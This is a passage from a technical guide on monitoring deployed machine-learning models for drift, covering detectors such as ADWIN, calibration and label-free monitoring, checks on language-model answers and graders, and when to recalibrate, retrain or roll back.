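ADWIN is well suited to sudden changes but slower when drift is gradual, because the two parts of the window then differ less. *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting* added artificial drift to a month of electricity data and applied ADWIN directly to the data. The first alert came on 11 March when the drift reached 30% or more by the end of March, and on 23 March when it reached only 10%. In the 10% case, about three quarters of the drift had occurred by the first alert.

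Because ADWIN compares a model only with its own recent past, it can't detect that a model has performed poorly since its first day. After it drops the older values, the worse performance becomes the new reference, and the alerts stop even if the error remains high. It also sets no minimum size for a change, so with enough data it will signal one too small to matter. Its false-alarm limit applies to each step separately, whereas a confidence sequence limits the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life. A team can use ADWIN to detect when something changed or to trigger updates, but it needs a separate test to show that error is still within the agreed limit.

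### Which measures to watch

Calibration worsened first in two of the hospital systems described earlier. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the AUROC as easy to interpret but slow to reveal a change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system for COVID-19 patients that monitored calibration directly. After every 500 admissions, the system checked the model's calibration on the most recent 2,000 patients and updated the model if miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated models stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic.

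Feng and colleagues compared three rules for monitoring a simulated readmission model. The first requires the model's positive and negative predictions to be right often enough on average, the second requires this in each of several chosen subgroups, and the third and strictest requires that the predicted risks are not too extreme for any group of patients. They simulated 12 kinds of sudden change, varying how many patients were affected and how much their risk rose. Among the methods that corrected for the model's effect on treatment, the strictest rule consistently detected the change best. Its advantage tended to be largest when the harm was small or affected few patients. However, it can raise an alarm about a small group for which the model was never well calibrated, so the hospital may need to recalibrate the model before monitoring it.

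Davis and colleagues note that current practice is to monitor and update a model for the whole patient population, so overall error can hide harm to a subgroup, just as overall coverage can. Testing subgroups separately avoids this, but each extra test uses part of the false-alarm budget. The hospital should therefore choose in advance a few groups for which errors would do the most harm or training data were scarce.

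The baseline also has to match the season. Suppose a model's error is 8% every July and 14% every January. With a July baseline and a 5-point tolerance, a monitor with enough data would sound an alarm every January. Comparing each January with the previous one avoids these false alarms but leaves only a month of cases for each baseline. A baseline drawn evenly from a full year has more cases but cannot show whether this January is worse than earlier ones.

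### When the model's use changes the outcomes

As with the intensive-care predictions described earlier, a correct warning can look wrong if staff act on it and prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those flagged would deteriorate without extra care. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 cases.

| | Without extra care | With extra care |
|---|---|---|
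| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that appear correct | 40% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorating patients who were flagged | 69% | 53% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 98% | 98% |

The model is as accurate as before and has spared 20 people, but a monitor would report a serious decline. In simulations from *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points made the share of correct alerts look about 65% lower than it was, and the share of events flagged about 40% lower. If the hospital measures its baseline before staff see the predictions, this effect can trigger an alarm soon after release.

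Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by estimating how much the model changed the overall event rate:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in event rate / share of patients flagged)

In the example, the event rate fell 2 points, from 5.8% to 3.8%, and the model flagged 10% of patients. The corrected share is 20% + 2%/10% = 40%, which is the right answer. In practice nobody observes the 5.8%, so the hospital has to estimate it from the treatment's effect and the number of extra patients treated. The result will be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records.

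The last row of the table needs no correction, so the share of unflagged patients who stay well is useful to monitor. This holds only if the model affects care through its alerts alone. If staff begin to check unflagged patients less often, more of those patients may deteriorate.

A model can also perform well on monitoring metrics while harming patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical clinic that uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited most, no longer receive it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUROC rises. The researchers also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated before and after release has not changed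 any treatment that matters to the outcome. Stable calibration may therefore mean that doctors are ignoring the model.

One remedy is to withhold the predictions for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues warn that this raises ethical problems once doctors rely on the model, because the patients without predictions may receive worse care. Another remedy is to choose treatment partly at random. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, this sped up detection when the drift affected patients who received a follow-up appointment. It slowed detection when the drift affected those who did not, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group. A monitor that ignored the model's effect on treatment was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. Part of its speed came from a fall in correct alerts that began as soon as the model was in use,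 before any drift.

Changes in how much doctors trust the model complicate monitoring further. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, found in simulations that too much trust can delay the detection of a decline in the model's performance. To separate changes in trust from drift, a hospital needs to know what staff did with each prediction. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend recording whether an alert reached a clinician, how the clinician responded, how long it took and what treatment followed. They also suggest introducing a model in one department at a time, so that departments still waiting can serve as a comparison.

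## Monitoring when true outcomes are late or missing

A lender may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and a card company may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). Until then, a team can monitor only the model's inputs and predictions, which can reveal some kinds of drift but not all.

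### Why some drift leaves no trace

In pure concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. A fixed model then receives the same mix of inputs, so it produces the same mix of predictions and confidence scores. Anything a monitor calculates from these has the same distribution as before, so collecting more data doesn't help. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares, showing that no monitor that relies only on scores calculated from the inputs can beat chance under pure concept drift.

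Fraud can come close to this case. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes attackers who change the fraud itself while still matching the statistical profile of legitimate payments.

Solozobov checked the limit on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club, using a simple model trained on loans from 2008. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of a later year's loans did not change any of the four monitoring measures. This had to be the result, because none of the measures uses outcomes. If a model is wrong about 10% of loans, reversing a random 25% of outcomes raises its error to 30%, and these measures would not detect the increase.

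Even when the inputs change, they may not show how much harm the change has done. In the influenza example, 5% of patients had influenza and 13.5% had fever with a cough. A model that gives patients with these symptoms a 30% chance of influenza, but predicts the disease only above 50%, never predicts it. The model is therefore wrong only for the patients who have influenza, and its error rate is 5%.

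Now suppose that the share of patients with fever and a cough rises to 24%. Either a covariate shift or a label shift could produce exactly these inputs. In a covariate shift, patients with given symptoms are as likely to have influenza as before, so 8% of all patients have it and the model's error is 8%. In a label shift, influenza has become more common but its symptoms are the same, so 20% of patients have it and the error is 20%.

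In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that a team can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on new inputs only if its assumptions about the drift are strong enough to determine P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Every method of estimating harm without outcomes therefore relies on an assumption that the team cannot confirm from the inputs alone.

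### Measuring change in the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between one input's cumulative distributions in the two sets. With large samples, such tests give significant results even for trivial changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers in each period, the test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would conclude that its population has changed. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

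Banks more often use the population stability index, which measures the size of a change:

index = the sum over all groups of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

where p is a group's share when the bank built the model and q is its share now. If a 50/50 split becomes 60/40, the index is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022, or about 0.04. A common rule in credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more as a substantial one. A 50/50 split would have to reach about 74/26 to count as substantial. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses 0.2 as the upper cut-off.

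Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that these cut-offs ignore the sample size and the number of groups. Suppose an input has ten groups of equal size and its distribution has not changed. Chance alone then gives an average index of about 9 divided by the number of new customers, which is 0.0009 for 10,000 customers and 0.09 for 100. With 100 customers, the index would exceed 0.1 in about one sample in three. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period, so a team should merge rare groups before calculating it.

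Teams usually calculate the index for one input at a time, which misses changes in how inputs combine. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients were over 60 and half smoked last year, and the same is true this year. If the smokers were mostly under 60 last year but are mostly over 60 now, the index is still zero for both age and smoking. A classifier test can detect this change. The team trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then tests it on cases left out of training. With 200 test cases, half from each period, an accuracy of 57% or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The inputs that the classifier relies on most also show what has changed.

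None of these measures shows whether a change did harm. If a model is wrong for 10% of men and 10% of women, and the mix of men and women shifts from 50/50 to 90/10, the index is 0.88 but the error is still 10%. Reversing outcomes, as Solozobov did, doesn't change the index, however much harm it does.

An index can also stay high for so long that it no longer works as an alarm. In the unaltered Lending Club data, the index for the inputs was above 0.5 in every year from 2009. Solozobov's combined score reached its highest severity level in 2011 and stayed there until the data ended in 2018. Every year was compared with 2008, so a team that updated its baseline would have seen more variation. But updating the baseline every year can hide a slow change that adds up over a decade.

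### Estimating error from confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a simple estimate of a model's error rate called average thresholded confidence. The team running the model uses labelled cases from before release to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. For example, if a model got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and its confidence was below 62% on 100 of the 1,000, the threshold is 62%. If 180 of 1,000 new cases fall below 62%, the estimated error rate is 18%. In tests on image and text data, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

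The estimate is useful only if confidence falls as error rises. In the earlier clinic example, drift raised the error rate from 15.2% to 24% without changing any confidence score, so this method would still have estimated it at 15.2%.

Confidence can also fall by much less than accuracy does. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tracked the average of 1 minus the model's top probability, which equals the expected error if the model is well calibrated. For a model trained on Telegram data from January, this average rose from 21% to 24% by May, while the true error rose from 13% to 35%. On Reddit data from 2019 to 2023, the average rose by 3 percentage points and the true error by 19. Both increases in the average were too small to show how serious the decline in accuracy was.

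### Predicting the model's errors

A second model can learn where the deployed model tends to be wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, combine such a model with the confidence sequences that Podkopaev and Ramdas used for labelled data. The method has four steps:

1. Train the second model on labelled cases to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the input.
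2. On other labelled cases, choose a cut-off above which an input counts as a likely error. At most 20% of these flags may be false, and within that limit the cut-off should catch as many errors as possible.
3. After release, count the flagged inputs and calculate a lower bound on the share of true errors.
4. Sound the alarm when this bound exceeds the level from before release by more than the tolerance.

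Suppose the deployed model got 100 of 1,000 labelled cases wrong before release. The second model flagged 90 of those 1,000 cases, of which 72 were real errors and 18 were false flags. The second model later flags 160 of 1,000 unlabelled cases. If at most 18 of these are false flags, at least 142 are real errors. A cautious version of the test compares 142 with the 100 errors from before release. A more sensitive version compares it with the 72 errors that the second model caught. Both versions also subtract margins for chance.

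The second model doesn't need to be accurate, as long as it tends to give higher scores to cases with larger errors. In the experiments on tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. The second model can do well when the deployed model has a clear weakness. For example, one image classifier often failed on photographs of blond men, and the number of flags rose when the researchers showed it more of these photographs.

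The limit on false alarms holds only if false flags do not become more common. In the experiments, this condition was met about half the time. When false flags did become more common, the increase was often less than 1% of all cases, so a tolerance of one percentage point or more would cover most of it.

The researchers tested the method on 7,273 artificial shifts, created by leaving part of the population out of the training data and reintroducing it later. The sensitive version detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because each method was scored only on the harmful shifts it would have detected with the true errors, which numbered 2,971 for one method and 1,218 for the other.

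Results on real changes were weaker. The researchers trained models to predict incomes in one American state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. The sensitive version detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though just 2% of its alarms were false. A team should therefore take an alarm from this method seriously, but the lack of one is poor evidence that the model is still accurate. A new kind of error may not resemble anything in the second model's training data, and pure concept drift adds no flags.

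### Disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. If they give different answers to new inputs, the training data did not determine those answers, and the deployed model may be wrong. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that uses this idea.

D3M uses a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible weights. Before release, the team draws a batch of inputs that the network was not trained on and samples many versions of the network from those weights. It counts how often each version's answers differ from the network's average prediction and records the highest rate of disagreement. Repeating this for many batches shows what rates are normal. After release, the team does the same with each new batch and raises an alert if the highest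 rate exceeds, say, 90% of the earlier ones. The team doesn't need the training data after release, which helps when those data are private medical records.

The researchers compared D3M with other methods on three changes known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, a new version of a standard photo collection, and tissue slides from other hospitals. Each method was set to raise false alarms 10% of the time. The table shows how often each method detected each change in batches of 10 and 50 cases.

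| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photos, 10 | Photos, 50 | Slides, 10 | Slides, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test (MMD-D) | 9% | 27% | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Classifier test | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

The classifier test was the best method for 50 heart patients but almost useless for the photos. Detectron, an older disagreement method, did about as well as D3M but must train new models on every batch. D3M's results varied widely between runs. With 50 heart patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs.

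A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised a false alarm. A model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 lost accuracy when tested on older patients, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. However, the 10% false-alarm rate in the table applies to each batch, so false alarms build up over repeated tests, as they do with the ordinary tests described earlier.

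D3M's guarantees assume that the right answer for a given input has not changed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M can fail even when this holds. If the alternative models already disagree with the deployed model as much on old inputs as on new ones, D3M is hardly more likely to sound an alarm when there is harm than when there is none, and larger batches do not help. This is less likely to happen when the deployed model starts out accurate.

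Disagreement between models can also cause a false alarm when the deployed model is still right. For example, if new patients are older than any in the training data, other models that fit the old data may give different answers for them even if the deployed model handles them well. Amoukou and colleagues described this weakness and tested Detectron on health-survey data. Before any shift had occurred, it raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests with 100 cases. With 8,593 cases, it detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 74%, with 4% false alarms.

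Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models could reveal concept drift. This can't work if all the models are fixed, because their disagreement then depends only on the inputs, but it could work if one of them had learned from more recent outcomes.

### Language models without a recorded right answer

Nobody records a right answer for most chatbot conversations, so waiting for outcomes does not help. A team has to create its own evidence of how well the model is working, and each method has different weaknesses.

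**Fixed questions with refreshed answers.** The team asks the model the same questions every week and keeps the answer key up to date. Staff can update the key by hand, or a program can fetch current answers from official websites, as in the Chinese test of real-time questions described earlier. Half of the questions might have permanent answers and half changing ones. If the score falls only on the changing questions, the facts have probably changed. If it falls on both, part of the system has probably changed, such as the model version, the instructions or the search software.

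Repeating the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a model takes the same 200-question test each month, and this month it misses 12 questions it got right last month and gets 3 right that it missed. Its score drops by only 4.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance if the two tests had used different questions. But because the questions are the same, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the team should ask each question several times. It should also replace some questions regularly, since users' interests change and old questions may leak into training data.

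People can label a small sample of the model's real answers, such as a few hundred a month. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) studies how to choose which cases to label when the budget is fixed. One approach divides the cases into groups by how likely they are to be wrong, samples from each group, and weights the results.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 look doubtful. Staff check 100 doubtful answers and find 30 wrong, then check 100 of the others and find 2 wrong. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated error rate of (1,000 × 30% + 9,000 × 2%)/10,000 = 4.8%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 16%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, only slightly better than the 1.5 for a simple random sample of 200. The larger benefit is that staff see 30 mistakes from the doubtful group, compared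 with about six in the simple random sample.

**Model graders.** A second language model can grade every answer, but it can drift too. A grader with an old training cutoff may mark the name of a new prime minister as wrong. Its standards may also change when its developer updates it. To check for this, the team can have the grader re-mark the same set of old, human-graded answers each month. If the pass rate rises from 88% to 92% on live answers and from 85% to 89% on the old ones, the grader has probably become more lenient.

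The old answers can't show whether the grader is accurate on recent events, so people also need to grade some new answers. The team can then correct the grader's bias with the method from the previous section, which adds the difference between human and model grades.

Evidence from a related kind of monitor supports rechecking monitors after every model update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In one comparison, updating the model lowered AUROC by 0.08 for classifiers that read its responses and by 0.03 for those that read the prompts. Retraining the classifiers typically recovered about 98% of the loss.

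**User corrections.** Complaints are easy to collect, but they don't measure the error rate. A participant in a NIST workshop warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. Users also can't correct mistakes they don't notice, and someone who is given last year's tax rule may not know it has changed. Corrections are most useful for showing staff where to look. If complaints about tax answers rise from 2 to 9 per 1,000, staff can check a sample of those answers.

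**Shifts in prompts.** The team can sort prompts by topic, language and type of user, then apply the stability index or a classifier test. A new type of user deserves more attention than a gradual change in topics, because models in the LENS tests described earlier did far worse on prompts from unfamiliar groups than on later prompts from the same service. The risk also depends on who is asking, since a vague answer about drug doses may be harmless to a doctor but dangerous to a patient. The team still needs the fixed question set, because measuring prompts won't reveal when the model starts answering the same question differently.

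### What NIST found

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, suggests that many organisations have not solved these problems. It draws on three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry and research, and on a review of 87 papers. The researchers sorted monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What a team monitors |
|---|---|
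| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service remains consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and the quality of its outputs |
| Security | Vulnerability to attacks and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society |

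Drift falls under functionality. Participants asked how to detect when a model becomes stale and how monitoring for drift should change when a team intervenes often. They also lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for action and good reference answers. Some kinds of decline show up only after long tracking, which adds to the cost. How often to monitor and what should trigger a new evaluation remained open questions.

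The report documents what practitioners said and what the literature contains, but it does not test monitoring methods or measure how often these problems occur. The review included no papers released after June 2025, so it may miss later progress. Its list of gaps is still useful to a team writing a plan, because the team will have to set its own baselines, thresholds and schedule.

### A layered plan

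Teams can continuously monitor signals that take few resources to collect and use them to trigger more demanding checks. The schedule below is a starting point for a team with a few staff. Some rows apply only to language models.

| Signal | When | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs, or failed searches | Continuously | Check the data feed and recent software changes the same day |
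| Large stability index, or a successful classifier test | Weekly | Find which inputs changed and estimate harm for those cases |
| More predicted errors, more disagreement or lower confidence | Weekly | Label 100 extra cases from the affected group |
| Lower score on the fixed questions | Weekly and after every update | Check the documents if only changing facts are affected, and the latest update otherwise |
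| Change in the model grader's marks | Weekly | Regrade the old answers, then have people check new ones |
| Cluster of user corrections | Daily | Label a sample of answers on that topic |
| Higher error in a random labelled sample | Monthly, even if every other signal is quiet | Label a larger sample and alert the person responsible for the model |
| True outcomes arrive | As they arrive | Calculate the real error and compare it with the earlier estimates |

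Missing and delayed inputs come first because they were closely associated with falling calibration in the hospital systems described earlier, and because staff can see them immediately. The comparison in the last row shows whether the harm estimates are worth keeping. If predicted errors have stayed flat through two real declines, the team should stop relying on the estimates.

The monthly random sample has to run on a fixed schedule, because pure concept drift may not trigger any of the signals that are easier to collect. People can label a chatbot's answers within days. A lender can't know after a month whether a three-year loan will be repaid, but it can use missed early payments as a partial outcome.

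With 100 labels a month, a team would almost certainly detect a rise in error from 10% to 30% in the first sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13% in a single test, it would need about 670 labels, which would take nearly seven months to collect. If a 3-point rise would do serious harm, the team needs more labels each month.

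## Choosing between recalibration, retraining and rollback

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the right response depends on the cause. Suppose a faulty connection starts sending a blood pressure of zero for every patient. A model retrained on those records learns to ignore blood pressure, and it will be worse than the old model once someone repairs the connection.

| Cause | Typical signs | Repair |
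|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Missing, frozen or impossible values, often from one day to the next | Fix the feed and use a fallback until it works |
| Faulty release | Error rises after a new version, but not when the old version runs on the same cases | Roll back to the old version |
| Changed inputs | Poor results only on unfamiliar cases | Send those cases to a fallback, then retrain with labelled examples of them |
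| Changed base rate | Risks too high or too low for everyone, with the ranking intact | Correct the intercept |
| Noisier or weaker inputs | Risks too extreme, with a slope below 1 | Recalibrate the intercept and slope |
| Changed relations | Worse ranking of familiar cases | Retrain on recent data |

The data feed is the first thing to check because the check is quick and a broken feed can look like most of the other causes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compares each input's average, spread and share of missing values with a clean baseline, and looks for values that have stopped changing. It also tracks how much an input usually moves from one case to the next, since scrambling its values leaves the average and spread almost the same. These checks caught 99.9% of the bad records in a test with obvious corruption, but only 0.5% in a test designed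 to evade them.

The cause of the drift often remains uncertain. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* describes a system that estimates the probability of each kind of drift and uses those probabilities to weight the expected benefit of each repair. It assumes that a recalibration costs 0.2 units, a rollback 1.5 and a retraining 12. At those costs, a team loses little by trying recalibration first. *Learning from drops*, a paper on AI and cancer blood tests, recommends matching the size of the update to the damage and to the amount of new data.

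### Drift in level and drift in structure

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a risk model goes out of date. In level drift, the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, but the inputs keep their relative weights, so a new intercept repairs the model. In structural drift, the weights no longer apply and must be re-estimated.

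The data cover 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive-care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, from 2010 to 2020. Taken one at a time, 22 of 48 characteristics had an association with death that varied over time, which looks like structural drift. For example, the odds ratio linking cardiac arrest to death rose from 2.58 to 4.00.

A model combining 37 characteristics held up much better. The researchers split the admissions into five equal groups by date, fitted the model to the earlier groups and tested it on the next one. The AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 and the calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.19. But in the last period, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. The calibration intercept was −0.204. Subtracting 0.204 from every patient's log-odds would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 45%, and one of 20% to 17%.

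Liberski and colleagues attribute the contrast to changes in individual factors that partly cancelled out. They conclude that their data show no need to rebuild such a model over ten years. Their test doesn't support a conclusion about that long a span, because they tested each version only on the period right after its training data, and the longest of these periods was about three years. The number of contributing units also fell from 29 to 15, so the overall risk may have changed partly because different hospitals were taking part.

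A team may have too few new outcomes to retrain a model, even when there is some structural drift. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how many retraining requires. They built a score from a 2015 survey of American school students and applied it to four later surveys up to 2023. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

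With 250 new labels, re-estimating the whole model lowered the typical AUROC by about 0.04. Correcting only the intercept gave better results in all 50 repetitions. About 10% of students reported an attempt, so 250 labels contain only about 25 attempts from which to estimate the effects of 14 predictors. Correcting the intercept requires estimating only one number, but it still takes a fair amount of data. With 1,000 labels, the corrected score met the researchers' calibration standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions, and with 2,000 labels it did so in 92% to 100%.

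### Ten years of recalibration

Davis and colleagues tested repeated recalibration on data from 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then used operations from 2014 to 2023 to compare these original models with copies that a monitoring system updated.

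The system tracked calibration continuously, and the ADWIN detector raised an alert only when calibration got worse. ADWIN also identified the recent cases that reflected current conditions. The system then ran a statistical test on those cases to select the mildest adequate option. The options, which did not include full retraining, were no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or a flexible correction curve.

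| Model | Recalibrations | Calibration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 (2014, 2018) | Stabilised | Not restored |
| Readmission | 6 (two in 2014, one in 2017, one in 2018, two in 2020) | Restored | Restored |
| Pneumonia | 4 (2014, 2016, two in 2020) | Stabilised | Not restored |

Recalibration can change accuracy because accuracy depends on a threshold. The researchers counted patients as high-risk for readmission if their predicted risk was above 8.8%. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so lowering the predicted risks to match would move many patients below the threshold. Most of those patients are never readmitted, so no longer counting them as high-risk would raise accuracy.

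However, the updated model missed more of the patients who did return. Its sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients it flagged, fell below the starting level of 69%, while the original model's sensitivity had risen. A model that flagged nobody would have been about 91% accurate in 2013, compared with 68% for the real one. Restored accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the readmission model became more useful. The study also cannot show whether retraining would have restored accuracy for death and pneumonia.

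Updating had mixed effects on the accuracy gaps between groups. The gap between women and men widened in all three original models. Updating brought it back to near its starting size for readmission, limited its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. The original pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

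The gap between men and women in the pneumonia model's calibration widened for a less worrying reason. Before the update, calibration had deteriorated for men but not for women, which had narrowed the gap. Updating improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of cases, and the gap returned. A team that judged the update only by that gap would have rejected it, even though it made the predictions more reliable for men. Setting limits on each group's own error as well as on the difference between groups is safer.

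### Fixed schedules and triggered updates

An earlier study by Davis and colleagues, on kidney injury after a heart procedure, favoured updates triggered by monitoring. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that, in that study, one retraining and two recalibrations in six years gave better calibration than retraining every year.

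*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found the opposite in simulations. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings over 10,000 cases, with drift starting halfway through. The table shows average accuracy after the drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| When the model retrains | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
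| When error passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detects a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The triggers did badly because they used their retraining budget at the wrong time or left much of it unused. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the drift, in response to random noise. ADWIN used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. The triggers did lead under recurring drift, but this could be due to chance.

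A slow release process can also cause scheduled retrainings to be skipped. In Dasari's simulations, a retraining could not begin until the previous one had finished. When retraining was scheduled every 500 cases but took 520 from start to release, the system skipped every second one.

The strict budget explains much of the difference between the two studies. A false alarm in Dasari's simulations used up a retraining that the model needed later, whereas a mistaken recalibration does little harm and does not prevent the next one. When Dasari also let the model learn from each new case as its label arrived, the choice of policy made no practical difference. Learning this way requires fast labels, and the result comes from a simple linear model. A team that must wait for outcomes could combine a slow schedule with triggers and hold some retrainings in reserve, although Dasari did not test this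 combination.

### How often an update pays for itself

Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions a month and its error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. Each error costs $5, and each update costs $30,000 and returns the error rate to its starting level. One month after an update, the model is making 200 extra errors a month, which cost $1,000. After two months they cost $2,000 a month, and so on. Updating every T months therefore has an average monthly cost, in dollars, of

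500 × T + 30,000/T

The first term is the cost of the extra errors, and the second is the cost of the updates. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √60, or about 7.7 months. In general,

T = √(2C / (e × N × r))

where C is the cost of an update, e the cost of an error, N the number of decisions a month and r the monthly rise in the error rate, here 0.002.

| Months between updates | Extra errors, per month | Updates, per month | Total |
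|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,500 | $10,000 | $11,500 |
| 6 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| 7.7 | $3,873 | $3,873 | $7,746 |
| 12 | $6,000 | $2,500 | $8,500 |
| 24 | $12,000 | $1,250 | $13,250 |

Any interval from six months to a year costs within 10% of the minimum, so rough estimates of the inputs are good enough.

The formula assumes that error rises steadily, so it doesn't apply after a sudden change. It also sets no limit on acceptable error. In the example, the error rate rises by 1.5 points before each update, which may be too much for a medical model whatever the savings. The update cost has to include labelling, testing, staff time and any new approval, as well as the risk of a bad release. If one update in ten causes $20,000 of damage, the expected cost of an update rises from $30,000 to $32,000 and the best interval is 8 months. If label delays mean the newest usable data are always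 three months old, each new model starts three months behind. This adds $3,000 to the monthly cost but does not change the best interval.

The formula also assumes that the model will stay in use indefinitely. If the company plans to replace it in ten months, the best single update comes after five months and prevents $25,000 of errors. Since the update costs $30,000, the company should not update at all.

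Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, build this time limit into their calculation. They divide the cost of a retraining by the cost of getting every decision wrong for one period, which gives 30,000/(5 × 100,000) = 0.06 in the example. A retraining therefore costs as much as 6 points of extra error for a month. If training on one more period of data changes the error rate by at most L, the number of worthwhile retrainings over T periods is at most

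T − √(0.06/L)

With L = 0.002 and a horizon of 12 months, the limit is 6.5. The best number in the example is one, so this limit is mainly useful for ruling out retraining when little time remains. To decide whether to retrain, Regol and colleagues forecast the errors of the current model and of future models, using a simple regression on the results of past models. Their method also accounts for the forecasts' uncertainty, and it did better than existing methods on seven datasets.

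No retraining policy is best for every trade-off between retraining and errors. Sadeghian and colleagues compared six policies on 13 data streams. When one retraining counted as much as one error, the best policy on each stream was either to retrain regularly or to retrain after every detected change. When one retraining counted as much as 200 errors, no policy consistently ranked above the others.

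### Staged release and rollback

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, so a careful team releases it in stages. Sadeghian and colleagues designed a system that retrains only if a detector has found drift, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and the current model has lost a set amount of accuracy. Otherwise the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model first handles one case in five. If it does well, it handles every case while the old model runs in the background for comparison.

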